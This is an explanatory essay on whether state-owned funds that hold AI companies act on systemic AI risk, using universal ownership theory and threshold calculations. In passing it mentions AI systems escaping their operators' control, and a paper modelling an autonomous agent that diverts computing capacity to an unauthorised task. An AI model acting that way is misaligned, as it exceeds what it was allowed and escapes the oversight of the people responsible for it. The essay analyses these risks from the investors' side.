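# Sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds as owners of AI companies: do they act on systemic AI risk?

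## What are these funds, and how do they come to own AI companies?

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. Governments usually pay into such funds from oil revenue, trade surpluses or budget surpluses, and the funds buy shares, bonds and property, often abroad. A public pension fund also invests for decades ahead, but to pay pensions that the state has promised or that public employees have earned. Both kinds of fund hold large amounts of shares in the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Some state funds have also bought stakes in AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI while those companies were still private.

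### Who owns the money and who decides

The largest sovereign wealth fund is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global (GPFG), often called the Oil Fund. Despite its name, it does not pay pensions. The Norwegian state deposits the petroleum revenue that it does not spend through its budget, and it can withdraw money when spending exceeds that revenue. Norges Bank Investment Management's (NBIM's) *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) names the Norwegian people as the owner, represented by the government and the parliament, the Storting. NBIM's *The investments* describes how responsibility for the fund is divided. The Storting passed the law that frames the fund, and the Ministry of Finance has formal responsibility for it and issues the management mandate. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the money under that mandate, and its executive board has delegated the daily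 work to NBIM, a unit of the bank. Politicians therefore set the fund's objective, which is the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk, while NBIM's portfolio managers make decisions about individual holdings, such as whether to hold slightly more or less of Microsoft.

The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS) is a public pension fund for people who worked for the state of California and many of its local governments. It holds its assets in trust for them, so the state may not spend the money on something else. California's constitution gives a board of administration authority over the investments and requires it to act for the members. The board includes state officials, political appointees and representatives elected by the members. It sets the investment policy and the mix of assets, and a professional staff manages the investments within those limits.

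A strategic fund is a state-owned fund whose stated purpose includes building national industry or influence as well as earning a return. MGX, a technology investor in Abu Dhabi, is an example. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), the AI conglomerate G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched MGX in 2024, and its chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). So at least part of the capital comes from the government of Abu Dhabi. The founders and the board set the fund's purpose, and the board also oversees its investments. MGX has no visible equivalent of Norway's separation between ministry, central bank and portfolio manager.

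These labels overlap. Many strategic funds are sovereign wealth funds by any ordinary definition, and a fund can invest for strategic reasons in one deal and only for financial returns in the next.

### Through an index or through a private deal

Most state-backed money reaches AI companies without anyone deciding to invest in AI. A share index is a list of companies, each weighted by the market value of the shares that the public can trade. A fund that follows the index buys shares in every company on the list in those proportions. If Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, makes up a twentieth of the index, it makes up about a twentieth of the value of the fund's shares.

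The GPFG roughly tracks an index. Norway's finance ministry has based the equity part of the fund's benchmark, the yardstick for its returns, on the FTSE Global All Cap Index. At the end of 2025, that part covered 7,397 companies and the fund held shares in 7,201, according to *Key figures* from Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). NBIM may depart from the benchmark only within limits. Its mandate caps the expected volatility of the gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's at 1.25 percentage points, and at the end of 2025 that volatility was 0.37 points.

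The GPFG was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). This was down slightly from 22,683 billion kroner (about $2.3 trillion) on 30 June. At mid-year the fund held shares in about 7,100 companies, and its average stake in the world's listed companies was 1.5 percent. At the end of 2025 it owned more than 5 percent of only 68 companies. It may not hold more than 10 percent of a company's voting shares, except in listed property companies.

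Its stakes in the big technology companies are slightly below the average. Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 the fund owned 1.28 percent of Nvidia, 1.27 percent of Microsoft and 1.17 percent of Alphabet, Google's parent. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Press conference 12 August* (2026) values the fund's holdings at 612 billion kroner in Nvidia, 499 billion in Alphabet, 347 billion in Microsoft, 315 billion in Amazon and 169 billion in Meta. Together these five holdings are worth about 1,940 billion kroner, between 8 and 9 percent of the fund.

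An index holder's exposure to AI also grows when AI companies' share prices rise, even if it buys no more shares. Technology companies made up 28.5 percent of the GPFG's shares at the end of 2025 and 32.2 percent six months later. The value of those technology shares rose by about 965 billion kroner in that half-year, while NBIM's net purchases of all shares came to less than 13 billion. At a news conference reported by Fortune (2026), NBIM's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said chips were driving the fund's value "on a scale not seen before."

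Until recently, index investing gave funds shares in chip makers and the large listed companies that develop or host AI, but not in the specialised developers, which were private. That changed in 2026, when the developer xAI merged into Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which listed its shares in June. Before the listing, Tangen said that the GPFG keeps fairly close to global indexes and so would probably have to buy a little of the company (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Nicolai Tangen*). By the end of June, the fund held 0.05 percent of SpaceX, worth $1.22 billion.

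Index weighting probably explains most of the gap between that stake and the average of 1.5 percent. SpaceX planned to raise $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, which put roughly 4 percent of the company on the public market. An investor that takes its usual 1.2 or 1.3 percent of those tradable shares owns about 0.05 percent of the whole company.

Anthropic followed on 19 November 2026, listing on the Nasdaq and raising $81.3 billion in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as the largest initial public offering in history. Index funds can now buy its shares too, while OpenAI remains private.

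The other route is a direct stake, where a fund negotiates to buy shares from the company or its existing owners. In this case, the fund chooses to invest in a particular AI developer. MGX took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 and also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) connects such purchases with national plans, including the UAE's goal for AI to contribute 40 percent of its economic output by 2031.

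A fund's type does not determine how it comes to own an AI company. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, is a financial sovereign wealth fund, but it is also one of Anthropic's biggest backers, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). The GPFG invests in listed shares, bonds, property and renewable energy infrastructure, so it ordinarily cannot buy a stake in a private AI developer. A private stake acquired by negotiation can also become a holding of listed shares, as MGX's stake in Anthropic did in November, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*.

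### What an owner can do

Stewardship is investors' term for what an owner does to influence a company it holds. The most visible tool is voting. Shareholders elect directors and vote on matters such as executive pay at a company's annual meeting, usually with one vote per share. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) voted on 75,757 resolutions in the first half of 2026. It publishes how it intends to vote five days before each meeting, and in 2025 it voted with the board 94 percent of the time, according to its *Voting is one of our most important means of influence*.

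Dialogue is less public. The fund's staff meet directors or managers, ask questions and say what the fund expects. NBIM held 2,058 such meetings in the first half of 2026. Outsiders seldom learn what was said, so dialogue is the hardest tool to assess.

A shareholder proposal is a request that a shareholder, rather than the board, puts to a vote at the annual meeting. For example, a shareholder might propose that the company publish a report on how it tests its AI systems. In the United States, most such proposals do not bind the board even if they win a majority, so they work by embarrassing the company and showing that many shareholders support the request. A fund can file its own proposals, but much more often it votes on those filed by other shareholders.

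Exclusion bars a fund, on ethical grounds, from investing in a company. In Norway, the central bank's board made these decisions, mostly on the advice of an independent Council on Ethics, until the finance ministry suspended new exclusions in November 2025. Separately, Norges Bank Investment Management reports that it sold or declined to buy shares in 58 companies in 2025 for financial reasons, because it judged their environmental, social or governance risks too high. Either way, the shares end up with other investors who may care less about these issues, so threatening to sell may influence a company's board more than selling does.

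A fund that buys a stake directly from a developer can also negotiate terms before it pays. It can ask for a board seat, access to internal information, a veto over certain decisions, or a commercial promise such as a data centre in its home country. An index investor can't negotiate such terms because it buys its shares on an exchange from whoever is selling.

A shareholder's voting power depends on the company's share structure. Under dual-class shares, some shares carry more votes than others, typically so that founders keep control after selling most of the company. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which the founders hold ten with ten votes each, and the other 90 carry one vote each. The founders own a tenth of the capital but cast 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 percent, so they win every ordinary vote even if all the other shareholders oppose them. A fund with 1.3 percent of the capital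 would have about 0.7 percent of the votes.

SpaceX is an extreme case because Musk controls more than 80 percent of its voting rights, according to The Straits Times' *Norway's wealth fund holds US$1.2 billion stake in SpaceX* (2026). In the slides for its 2026 half-year results, Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) listed reduced voting rights among the ways shareholders' position was weakening worldwide. When a founder controls a company, a fund's vote against management can be little more than a public statement.

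### Three different things called AI risk

An investor that says it takes AI risk seriously may mean any of three things, and most of the confusion in this subject comes from treating them as the same.

It may mean an AI market correction, a sharp fall in the share prices of AI-related companies. NBIM publishes a scenario in which heavy spending on AI fails to produce the expected productivity gains and the stock market drops. This is a serious worry for a fund with nearly a third of its shares in technology, but it concerns the value of the portfolio and could happen without AI systems harming anyone.

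It may also mean harm to a company from its own use of AI. A bank whose lending model discriminates against some applicants may be fined and lose customers, so a shareholder has good reason to ask the bank's board who checks the model. Yet one such loss barely affects a fund that owns thousands of companies, and ordinary corporate governance has long dealt with similar problems.

Systemic AI risk is the risk that AI harms society or the economy as a whole, up to the point of catastrophe. Examples include an AI-assisted attack that disables a country's power grid or payment system, a weapon built with AI's help, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. Most of the damage would fall on people who neither own the developer nor buy from it. Systematic risk is a different term, from finance, for any risk that affects the whole market, so that an investor cannot remove it by spreading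 money over more companies. A catastrophe caused by AI would also be systematic for investors, but so would a recession unrelated to AI.

News reports often mention these worries together. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) mentions investors' fears of an AI bubble and the public's fear for "lives and livelihoods" in a single sentence. But the two can have opposite causes. In NBIM's scenario, share prices fall because AI achieves too little, whereas many of the gravest systemic dangers arise if AI achieves a great deal, and the developers' shares might well rise until the damage came. A fund can protect itself against a correction by selling some of its technology shares, but this would leave the danger to everyone else almost unchanged. We therefore can't infer much about a fund's attitude to systemic risk from evidence that it has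 prepared for a crash or asked companies to supervise their chatbots.

An investor with holdings across nearly the whole economy has a reason to act on systemic AI risk, because it would bear part of the damage wherever it fell. But a state that wants its own AI industry may prefer its fund to help developers go faster. The question is whether these owners use their votes, meetings and bargaining power to make AI companies take fewer risks with the rest of society.

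## Why might an owner of the whole market want AI companies to take fewer risks?

A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that its return depends on the whole economy more than on any one company. According to the theory of universal ownership, such an investor has a financial reason to care how the companies it owns affect one another. Suppose an AI developer's product helps criminals shut down a country's payment system. The developer's founder may lose little, but a fund that owns part of the developer also owns part of the banks that can't process payments and the shops that can't sell anything, so it bears some of the loss through those shares.

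Economists call a cost that a company imposes on outsiders an externality. Most investors can leave externalities to others, but a universal owner bears some of them through its other holdings.

### From pension funds to a theory

*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2022) traces the term "universal owner" to the 1990s and quotes an early version of the idea from *Watching The Watchers* (Monks and Minow, 1996). Monks and Minow observed that a pension fund can take an interest in pollution, vocational education and retraining. An owner of one company would refuse to pay for these because its competitors would not be paying.

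*The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (Hawley and Williams, 1997) reported that pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions investing on behalf of savers had come to own more than half of the shares of the 1,000 largest American corporations. In a later article, quoted in *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling, 2024), Hawley and Williams argued that these institutions were so diversified that they in effect owned the economy and bore the cost of any inefficiency in it. *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics* (Hawley, 2011) counted some sovereign wealth funds, including Norway's, among these owners because their mandates and practices resemble those of pension funds. NBIM, which manages Norway's fund, also describes itself as a universal owner, according to Gosling.

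Condon (2019) went further, arguing in *Externalities and the Common Owner* that diversified shareholders may rationally vote to steer a company away from maximum profit if its activities cost their other holdings more. Much of corporate law assumes instead that all shareholders want the company to make as much money as it can. In Condon's example, as Gordon summarises it, shareholders force a massive cut in production at ExxonMobil, whose products account for about 1 percent of global carbon dioxide emissions. Exxon's market value falls sharply, but diversified investors still gain overall because climate change does less damage to their other holdings. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock identified the weak point in this argument, which is that other oil producers might pump what Exxon doesn't.

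Diversification protects a fund against the misfortunes of single companies, since one company's loss is often a rival's gain, but it can't remove systematic risk. Gordon therefore concludes that a broadly diversified fund should put its limited effort into reducing market-wide dangers and leave the performance of individual companies to others. If Burger King runs its restaurants better, he points out, it will mostly take customers from McDonald's, so a fund that owns both gains little. The market-wide dangers he suggests are climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability.

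He also argues that a single large bank can set off a crisis, as Lehman Brothers did in 2008, but that no single oil company's emissions could shock the whole market. Enriques and Romano argue more generally that the economy has become so interconnected that trouble at one company can have macroeconomic consequences. An AI developer seems closer to the bank, because it could on its own release a model that helps someone make a weapon, or lose control of a system. A fund that changed that one developer's conduct might therefore remove a good deal of risk, more than it could by changing Exxon's.

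Few writers have applied universal ownership to AI. According to Gosling, Jon Lukomnik and Hawley listed AI among systemic risks as different as mining safety and gender diversity. The fullest treatment is *Financing Our Final Hour* by Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024), which extends the theory to risks that could kill a large part of humanity, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. They rated investors' leverage over advanced AI as medium and found no investor campaign on it. They also conceded that the financial case for universal owners to reduce such risks remained unclear, since hardly anyone had argued for it in public.

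*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to competing companies, which build products on it. The provider doesn't collect all of the gain from making its model safer, so it may invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In that case, an investor that owned both the provider and its customers would want the provider to invest more. The same investor would want the customers to spend less on safety, because competition generally pushes their spending above the level that maximises the industry's total profit.

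*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a risk closer to catastrophe. Companies hand computing capacity to an autonomous AI agent, which diverts part of it to an unauthorised task. The more capacity AI agents divert across the economy, the more likely a loss that hits everyone becomes. Investors pay less for AI capacity because they might suffer this loss, but each treats its probability as something they can't affect. Together, their investments make the loss more likely than any of them would choose. A universal owner is supposed to treat the probability as something it can help to change.

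### When should the fund oppose a risky step?

A simple formula shows what the theory implies. Suppose a fund holds the same share, *s*, of every listed company. A developer is considering a risky step, such as releasing a powerful model before it has finished testing it. The step would add *G* to the developer's value. It would also raise by *p* the probability of an event that destroys *L* of the value of the rest of the market, where *L* is a lasting loss and not a dip from which prices recover. The expected change in the value of the fund's shares is

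*s*(*G* − *pL*).

The fund loses on average whenever *pL* is greater than *G*, so it should oppose the step if *p* is above *G*/*L*.

In an invented example, the step would gain the developer $0.5 trillion, all listed companies together are worth $120 trillion, and the bad event would destroy a tenth of that, or $12 trillion. The threshold is then 0.5 divided by 12, or about 4.2 percent. If *p* were 5 percent, a fund with 1.5 percent of the market could expect to gain $7.5 billion from the developer and lose $9 billion on its other holdings. An investor whose only asset was the developer would favour the step at any value of *p*, unless the event would also ruin the developer.

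The threshold for opposing a step does not depend on the fund's size. A retired teacher with savings in a global index fund should oppose the same steps as a fund worth $2 trillion. Size affects only whether the investor can do anything about them.

The fund's motive for caution depends on whether it owns a larger share of the developer than of other companies. If it owns a share *d* of the developer and *s* of the other companies, the threshold becomes *d*/*s* times *G*/*L*. A fund with 5 percent of the developer and 1 percent of everything else should accept the step until *p* reaches about 21 percent, so a relatively large stake in the developer weakens that motive. The GPFG is in the opposite position with xAI. In June 2026 it owned 0.05 percent of SpaceX, xAI's owner, compared with its usual stake of 1.5 percent. With the same *G* and *L*, its threshold for a risky step by xAI would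 be about 0.14 percent, because it would receive very little of the gain but bear its usual share of the damage.

Gordon's hamburger example also suggests that *G* is often smaller for the fund than it looks. A developer that releases a model early may earn $0.5 trillion mainly by taking business from other developers. If four-fifths of that gain comes from companies the fund also owns, the market as a whole gains only $0.1 trillion, and the threshold drops to 0.8 percent. Much of what developers hope to win by racing is business taken from one another, so an index fund gets little from the race unless the losing developer is one it doesn't own, such as OpenAI.

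The calculation so far assumes that the fund cares only about its average return. Most investors would give up some average return to avoid a crash, which is why Gordon stresses risk. If the fund counts each dollar lost in a crash as two, the original threshold halves to 2.1 percent.

Fisch (2020) asked whether Gordon's argument goes too far, since investors earn extra return for bearing systematic risk, and a fund that reduces the risk may also reduce its future return. This objection is fair where a danger only makes returns more volatile. Removing that danger would raise share prices once, benefiting whoever owned shares at the time, and later buyers would earn less. But *pL* is an expected loss, so a fund that lowers *p* improves the average outcome as well as the worst one, and risk premiums are no reason for it to prefer the loss.

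Is *p* ever likely to be as high as 4 percent? *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks. Even assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective precautions, the experts gave every risk more than a 5 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome, and five of them more than 10 percent. These figures cover everything the whole industry does, whereas *p* is the risk added by one step by one developer. If a release contributed a tenth of a 10 percent danger, its *p* would be 1 percent. The fund in the first example should then let it go ahead, and the fund that owns the developer's rivals should still oppose it.

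### Does caution cancel the gains or postpone them?

The formula leaves out the best argument for going fast, which is that AI may make other companies more productive. A universal owner has shares in those companies too. Suppose this benefit, *B*, is worth $6 trillion, or 5 percent of the market. If the step brings the benefit and holding back would lose it permanently, the fund's expected change becomes *s*(*G* + *B* − *pL*), and the threshold rises to 6.5 divided by 12, or 54 percent. A fund that reasoned this way would accept a 50 percent chance of losing a tenth of the world's stock market, so it would be unlikely to push for caution.

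The result is very different if caution only delays the benefit. Investors value money less the later they receive it, and at a discount rate of 4 percent a year, getting $6 trillion one year late costs about $0.23 trillion. If the developer also loses its own gain entirely, perhaps because customers have gone elsewhere, the total cost of caution is $0.73 trillion and the threshold is about 6 percent.

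| What the market gives up through caution | Cost | Fund opposes the step if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's gain only | $0.5 trillion | 4.2 percent |
| The developer's gain, and other companies' gains for good | $6.5 trillion | 54 percent |
| The developer's gain, and one year's delay to other companies' gains | $0.73 trillion | 6 percent |
| The developer's gain, and five years' delay to other companies' gains | $1.57 trillion | 13 percent |
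| One year's delay to everyone's gains | $0.25 trillion | 2 percent |

Two universal owners could thus agree on how dangerous AI is and how much it will add to the economy, yet disagree about a particular release because one thinks a delay would only postpone the gains and the other thinks it would cancel them. Most precautions that a shareholder would plausibly request seem only to postpone the gains. A developer that spends six more months on testing, or releases a model to a few customers first, still has the model. A permanent ban on some capability would cancel gains, as would a delay that led to new rules and vetoes until nobody could release anything. Critics of AI regulation often fear such a delay.

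If governments responded to an AI catastrophe by shutting the technology down, the market would lose the $6 trillion benefit on top of the $12 trillion of damage. Under a one-year delay, the threshold would then fall from 6 percent to about 4 percent.

These figures assume that caution removes the added danger completely. If a year of extra testing removes only half of it, the threshold for a one-year delay doubles to about 12 percent. If a rival takes the same risky step in the meantime, the delay may remove almost none of the danger. Condon's Exxon example has the same problem, which is at least as serious in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first, and how countries face a similar choice if they expect other countries not to take comparable measures.

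A universal owner can ask every developer it owns to take the same precaution, which a single developer cannot do. This would still leave out private and state-backed developers, and it could raise suspicions about competition. Some economists worry that investors who own all the competitors in an industry will prefer them to compete less and charge more, and a delay that several developers adopted at the request of their common shareholders might have that effect. Gordon answers that each fund would make its own judgments, and that preventing economy-wide harm benefits consumers and employees as well as shareholders. This answer is stronger for a safety test than for a general slowdown, which would reduce competition along with risk.

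Regulation avoids much of this difficulty because a law also binds companies the fund doesn't own, at least within one country. Gordon therefore expects diversified investors to favour some regulation that a single company would resist, and NBIM has said it stands to gain from AI regulation.

### Who does the work?

A fund may have good reason to want caution but no way to bring it about, so Gosling sets two conditions before an investor may rely on universal ownership. The investor needs credible evidence that reducing the danger would improve the portfolio's risk-adjusted return, and evidence that investors have tools that can reduce it at acceptable cost. Gosling devised the test for climate change, and he doubts that investors' most ambitious climate goal meets either condition.

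For AI, the second condition looks harder to meet. Suppose somebody persuades a developer to take a precaution that cuts *p* by one percentage point. With *L* at $12 trillion, this is worth $120 billion to the owners of the market. A fund that owns 1.5 percent of the market gets $1.8 billion. The other $118.2 billion goes to investors who may have done nothing, and each of them would prefer to leave the work to someone else. The fund also can't be sure that its own work will achieve anything, and at a company with a controlling founder, its vote may change nothing.

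*Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) develops a version of this free-rider argument. As UAO Research (2026) summarises it, a firm that manages index funds pays the whole cost of serious engagement with a company, while the benefit spreads across the market and reaches the firm's competitors. Such firms therefore have an incentive to do too little and to defer to the company's managers. Low fees strengthen this incentive, since an index manager that charges 0.1 percent a year earns only $1.8 million a year in extra revenue from a $1.8 billion gain in its clients' wealth.

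This applies only partly to a state's fund. NBIM invests for a single owner and does not depend on fees from competing clients, so the full $1.8 billion would go to the fund it runs. This is one reason to expect more from funds like Norway's than from BlackRock or Vanguard. Gosling likewise attributes the universal owner's motive to asset owners, not the firms that manage the assets. UAO Research adds that Bebchuk and Hirst studied index managers, and that NBIM and some Canadian and Dutch pension plans clearly put more than the usual effort into stewardship. But even if a state fund did all the work, more than 98 percent of the benefit would go to others.

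The stakes are large enough that some effort should pay anyway. A campaign that raises the chance of that one-point cut by only one in a thousand is worth $1.8 million to the fund, roughly the cost of a few specialists for a year, and $120 million to all owners together. So a purely self-interested fund should do something about AI risk, but far less than its fellow shareholders would like.

Voting for a shareholder proposal that someone else has filed takes very little effort compared with filing one, recruiting other investors and arguing with a board for years. Gordon recommends that index funds mainly support efforts that others have started. They would back the disclosure of market-wide risks as a general policy and respond to specialised activists, but seldom start a campaign themselves. Weak incentives can therefore explain why a fund never files a proposal on AI safety, but they are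 a poor excuse for voting against a sensible one already on the ballot.

Company law is another obstacle, because directors owe their duties to the company they run, even though shareholders can usually vote as they like. As Gosling reports, Kahan and Rock argue that directors can hardly damage their own company's long-term interests to benefit its shareholders' other investments. Gordon (2023) replies that the law already lets directors favour investors who control the company. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien*, a Delaware case, a parent company had made its subsidiary pay large dividends and used its part of the money to look for oil elsewhere, although the subsidiary could have used the cash to expand. The court let the dividends stand because the other shareholders had received theirs in proportion. Gordon asks why diversified owners should not be allowed to pursue their interests elsewhere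 in the same way.

A fund may not need to win that argument with an AI developer. A catastrophe traced to the developer's product would probably bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, so its directors can adopt many precautions for the company's own sake. The fund's and the developer's interests conflict only over precautions that help the rest of the market but leave the developer worse off, even after accounting for those risks.

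### When money is not the main loss

If an AI catastrophe destroyed the entire market, *L* would be $120 trillion and the threshold would be 0.4 percent. But the formula stops making sense if the catastrophe kills everyone, because no investor would be left to bear the loss. Cash from selling shares beforehand would be worthless, and an insurer that had covered the risk could not pay. Since no trade pays off in such an outcome, investors have almost no reason to let its probability affect the prices they offer. High share prices for AI developers are therefore poor evidence that the danger is small. A fund also cannot protect itself by choosing its shares well, as Kemp and colleagues point out, because a global catastrophe reaches every company it could buy.

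A fund has reason to avoid such an outcome because it would kill the people for whom the fund invests. This reason concerns their welfare, so we need a different theory to account for it. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) starts from the observation that shareholders are ordinary people who care about other things besides money. Someone who would spend $100 of their own to prevent $120 of pollution damage would presumably want a company they own to do the same.

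The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave good works to individuals, who can give their dividends to charity. Hart and Zingales accept this where a donor can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could avoid it, but often no donor can. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind that mass killers use. A shareholder who donates the profits to gun control probably achieves less than Walmart would by not selling the magazines. An irreversible AI catastrophe is an extreme case, because no amount of donated dividends could repair the damage.

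In Hart and Zingales's model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one that earns more but does damage to people who are not its shareholders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, and votes for the clean action if λ is greater than the extra profit divided by the damage. If the dirty action earns an extra $10 million and does $40 million of damage, anyone with a λ above a quarter will vote for the clean one. The model also assumes that people feel responsible for what they decide and not for everything they own, so the same person may buy shares in a dirty company without discomfort and then vote to clean it up. This describes an index fund rather well, since it owns Nvidia because the index includes Nvidia but decides for itself how to vote.

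Universal ownership theory counts damage only when it reduces the value of the portfolio, while Hart and Zingales's model concerns damage that doesn't affect shareholders. AI could do both kinds of damage, so a fund that cared about both would oppose a risky step when *p*(*L* + λ*H*) is greater than *G*, where *H* is the harm to people that isn't reflected in share prices. If *H* is $48 trillion and λ is a quarter, the threshold in the first example falls from 4.2 to 2.1 percent. In an extinction, *H* would be enormous, and the fund's own beneficiaries would be among the victims, so even the selfish ones would want to prevent it.

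Share prices also leave out much of the harm from smaller disasters. Gosling cites a calculation by the law professor Roberto Tallarita that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have more than half of the world's people but provide only 8 percent of the revenues behind BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. An AI-assisted epidemic confined to those regions could kill millions of people and barely change *L*. Gordon makes a related point about rich countries, where share ownership is heavily concentrated among the wealthy. A fund that relied on universal ownership alone would weigh harm to people roughly in proportion to what they contribute to listed companies' profits.

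A fund can't adopt the broader aim on its own authority. In most countries, Gosling notes, those who invest other people's money may not give up financial return for social goals unless the beneficiaries have clearly asked them to. Universal ownership therefore appeals to fund managers in large part because it justifies caution in purely financial terms. State funds also have an unusual option, because a parliament that represents a sovereign fund's owners can write the instruction into its mandate. Savers in a private index fund have no easy way to tell the manager what they want.

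### What a long horizon and a state add

Most definitions of a universal owner, including the one in *Pension Funds as Universal Owners* (2011), contain the word *long-term*. An investor who expects to sell soon can hope someone else will own the shares when the damage comes. Suppose the danger from a step is spread evenly over ten years and buyers don't allow for it in the price. An investor who sells after two years bears a fifth of the expected loss, so its threshold is 21 percent instead of 4.2 percent. A sovereign wealth fund with no fixed payments rarely has to sell. A pension fund has to pay its members every month, but it can usually do so from contributions and investment income without selling much of the market.

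A long horizon also gives a fund reason to care more about distant losses. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a loss of $12 trillion in 30 years is worth $3.7 trillion today, and the threshold rises to about 14 percent. At 8 percent, which a more impatient investor might use, the threshold rises to 42 percent. The GPFG's declared mission is to safeguard and build wealth for future generations, and a fund that took those generations seriously would have grounds for choosing a low rate. Kemp and colleagues go further, arguing that an institution meant to last forever has a special duty not to contribute to events that could end it. They don't claim that such institutions fulfill this duty, and they find the GPFG's mission at odds with its contribution to climate change.

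However, patience probably matters less for AI than for climate change. If the loss came in five years, the threshold would be 5.1 percent at the lower discount rate and 6.1 percent at the higher one. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were judging dangers on about that timescale. If they are right, even a fairly impatient investor would still own its shares when the danger arrived, and the case for caution would not depend on concern for future generations.

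A state that owns a fund has a further reason that private investors lack, because a catastrophe that damaged companies everywhere would also reduce its tax revenue. Suppose a fund owns $1.8 trillion of shares, or 1.5 percent of the market, and its state's future tax revenue is worth $3 trillion. An event that destroyed a tenth of both would cost the state $480 billion, compared with $180 billion for the fund alone. The state's share of the developer's gain is still $7.5 billion, so it should oppose the step once *p* exceeds 1.6 percent.

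The same arithmetic can favour the developer. If the state expected the step to bring another $20 billion through data centres, contracts or influence at home, its threshold would rise back to 5.7 percent.

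## Why might a state-backed fund follow national strategy instead?

Unlike a private index fund, a state can gain from a new data centre beyond what its shares earn, so it has national gains to weigh against the danger of a risky AI release. Those gains can influence the state's fund only if the state's aims reach the people who buy and vote the fund's shares.

### How a state's aims reach a fund

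A state can most openly direct a fund towards national goals by writing them into its mandate. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) has the objective of advancing Vision 2030, the kingdom's plan to make its economy less dependent on oil, according to Global SWF's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023 as a vehicle dedicated to AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). A fund this narrow can hardly be a universal owner, since it holds a great deal of AI and little of the economy that AI might damage. Its managers are following their mandate when they favour fast growth in AI.

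Ministers or members of a ruling family may also sit on the board, as the UAE's national security adviser does at MGX. A chair can tell managers what to favour in a particular deal without writing anything down, so outsiders can't read the instruction as they could a published mandate. Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar (2013), in *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, warn that political influence often brings short-term goals, such as supporting struggling local companies. This would weaken the long-term focus that is supposed to make a sovereign fund careful.

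A state can also require its fund to invest at home. Before Norway had a fund, it spent oil money at home during the oil surge of the 1970s and 1980s. Bernstein and colleagues recount that much of its support for industry went to dying sectors such as shipbuilding, and much of the money for new ventures went to friends or relatives of politicians and officials. Norway's fund, the GPFG, now invests only abroad, which removes the temptation to use the money this way. A fund that builds AI data centres at home has a further reason to want fast AI development. The buildings earn money only if customers keep buying computing capacity, so a long pause could leave them half empty.

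A government may invest in an American developer in the hope of getting something else it wants, such as a licence to import advanced chips or closer military ties with Washington. Roll (2026), of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, argues that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar have used their funds to widen their options in foreign policy. He warns European governments about leaks of sensitive technology and about political influence. But such a bargain also gives the developer and its government influence over the fund, because an owner that will need more chips is badly placed to object to the developer's releases.

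Fear of retaliation can restrain even a fund with no strategic ambitions. In a letter to Norway's finance ministry, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), Norges Bank Investment Management cites a government commission's view that a large state fund may be more likely than comparable private investors to have its assets frozen or confiscated. The commission did not think this was happening generally. In January 2026 the Expert Council of Norway's Government Pension Fund Global said political risk was rising, and that in the most extreme case the fund could face higher taxes, regulatory intervention or even confiscation.

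Fear of Washington's reaction gives a fund a reason to keep quiet but, unlike a plan to build a national AI industry, no reason to want faster development. The Norwegian fund's largest technology holdings are American. If Washington regarded one of the fund's votes as foreign interference in a strategic industry, the harm to the fund could far outweigh anything the vote was likely to achieve.

### The Santiago Principles

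Long before the AI boom, governments of countries where the funds invested worried that the funds might have political motives. The funds responded in 2008 with the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code of 24 principles. The International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds' *Generally Accepted Principles and Practices*, which sets out the code, lists 23 member countries, including Norway, Singapore, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, China, Russia and the United States. Saudi Arabia, Oman and Vietnam were only observers.

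Under Principle 19, a fund should seek the highest financial return for the risk it takes and invest on economic and financial grounds. If it also weighs other considerations, it should set them out in its investment policy and disclose them publicly. According to the commentary, a government should set the fund's broad objectives but stay out of decisions about particular investments.

The code therefore allows a fund to pursue national strategy as long as it discloses that it is doing so. A fund that announced it was buying AI companies to build up a national industry could comply fully. According to a footnote, some or all of the principles may not be relevant to assets in the fund's home country, where many strategic funds do much of their investing.

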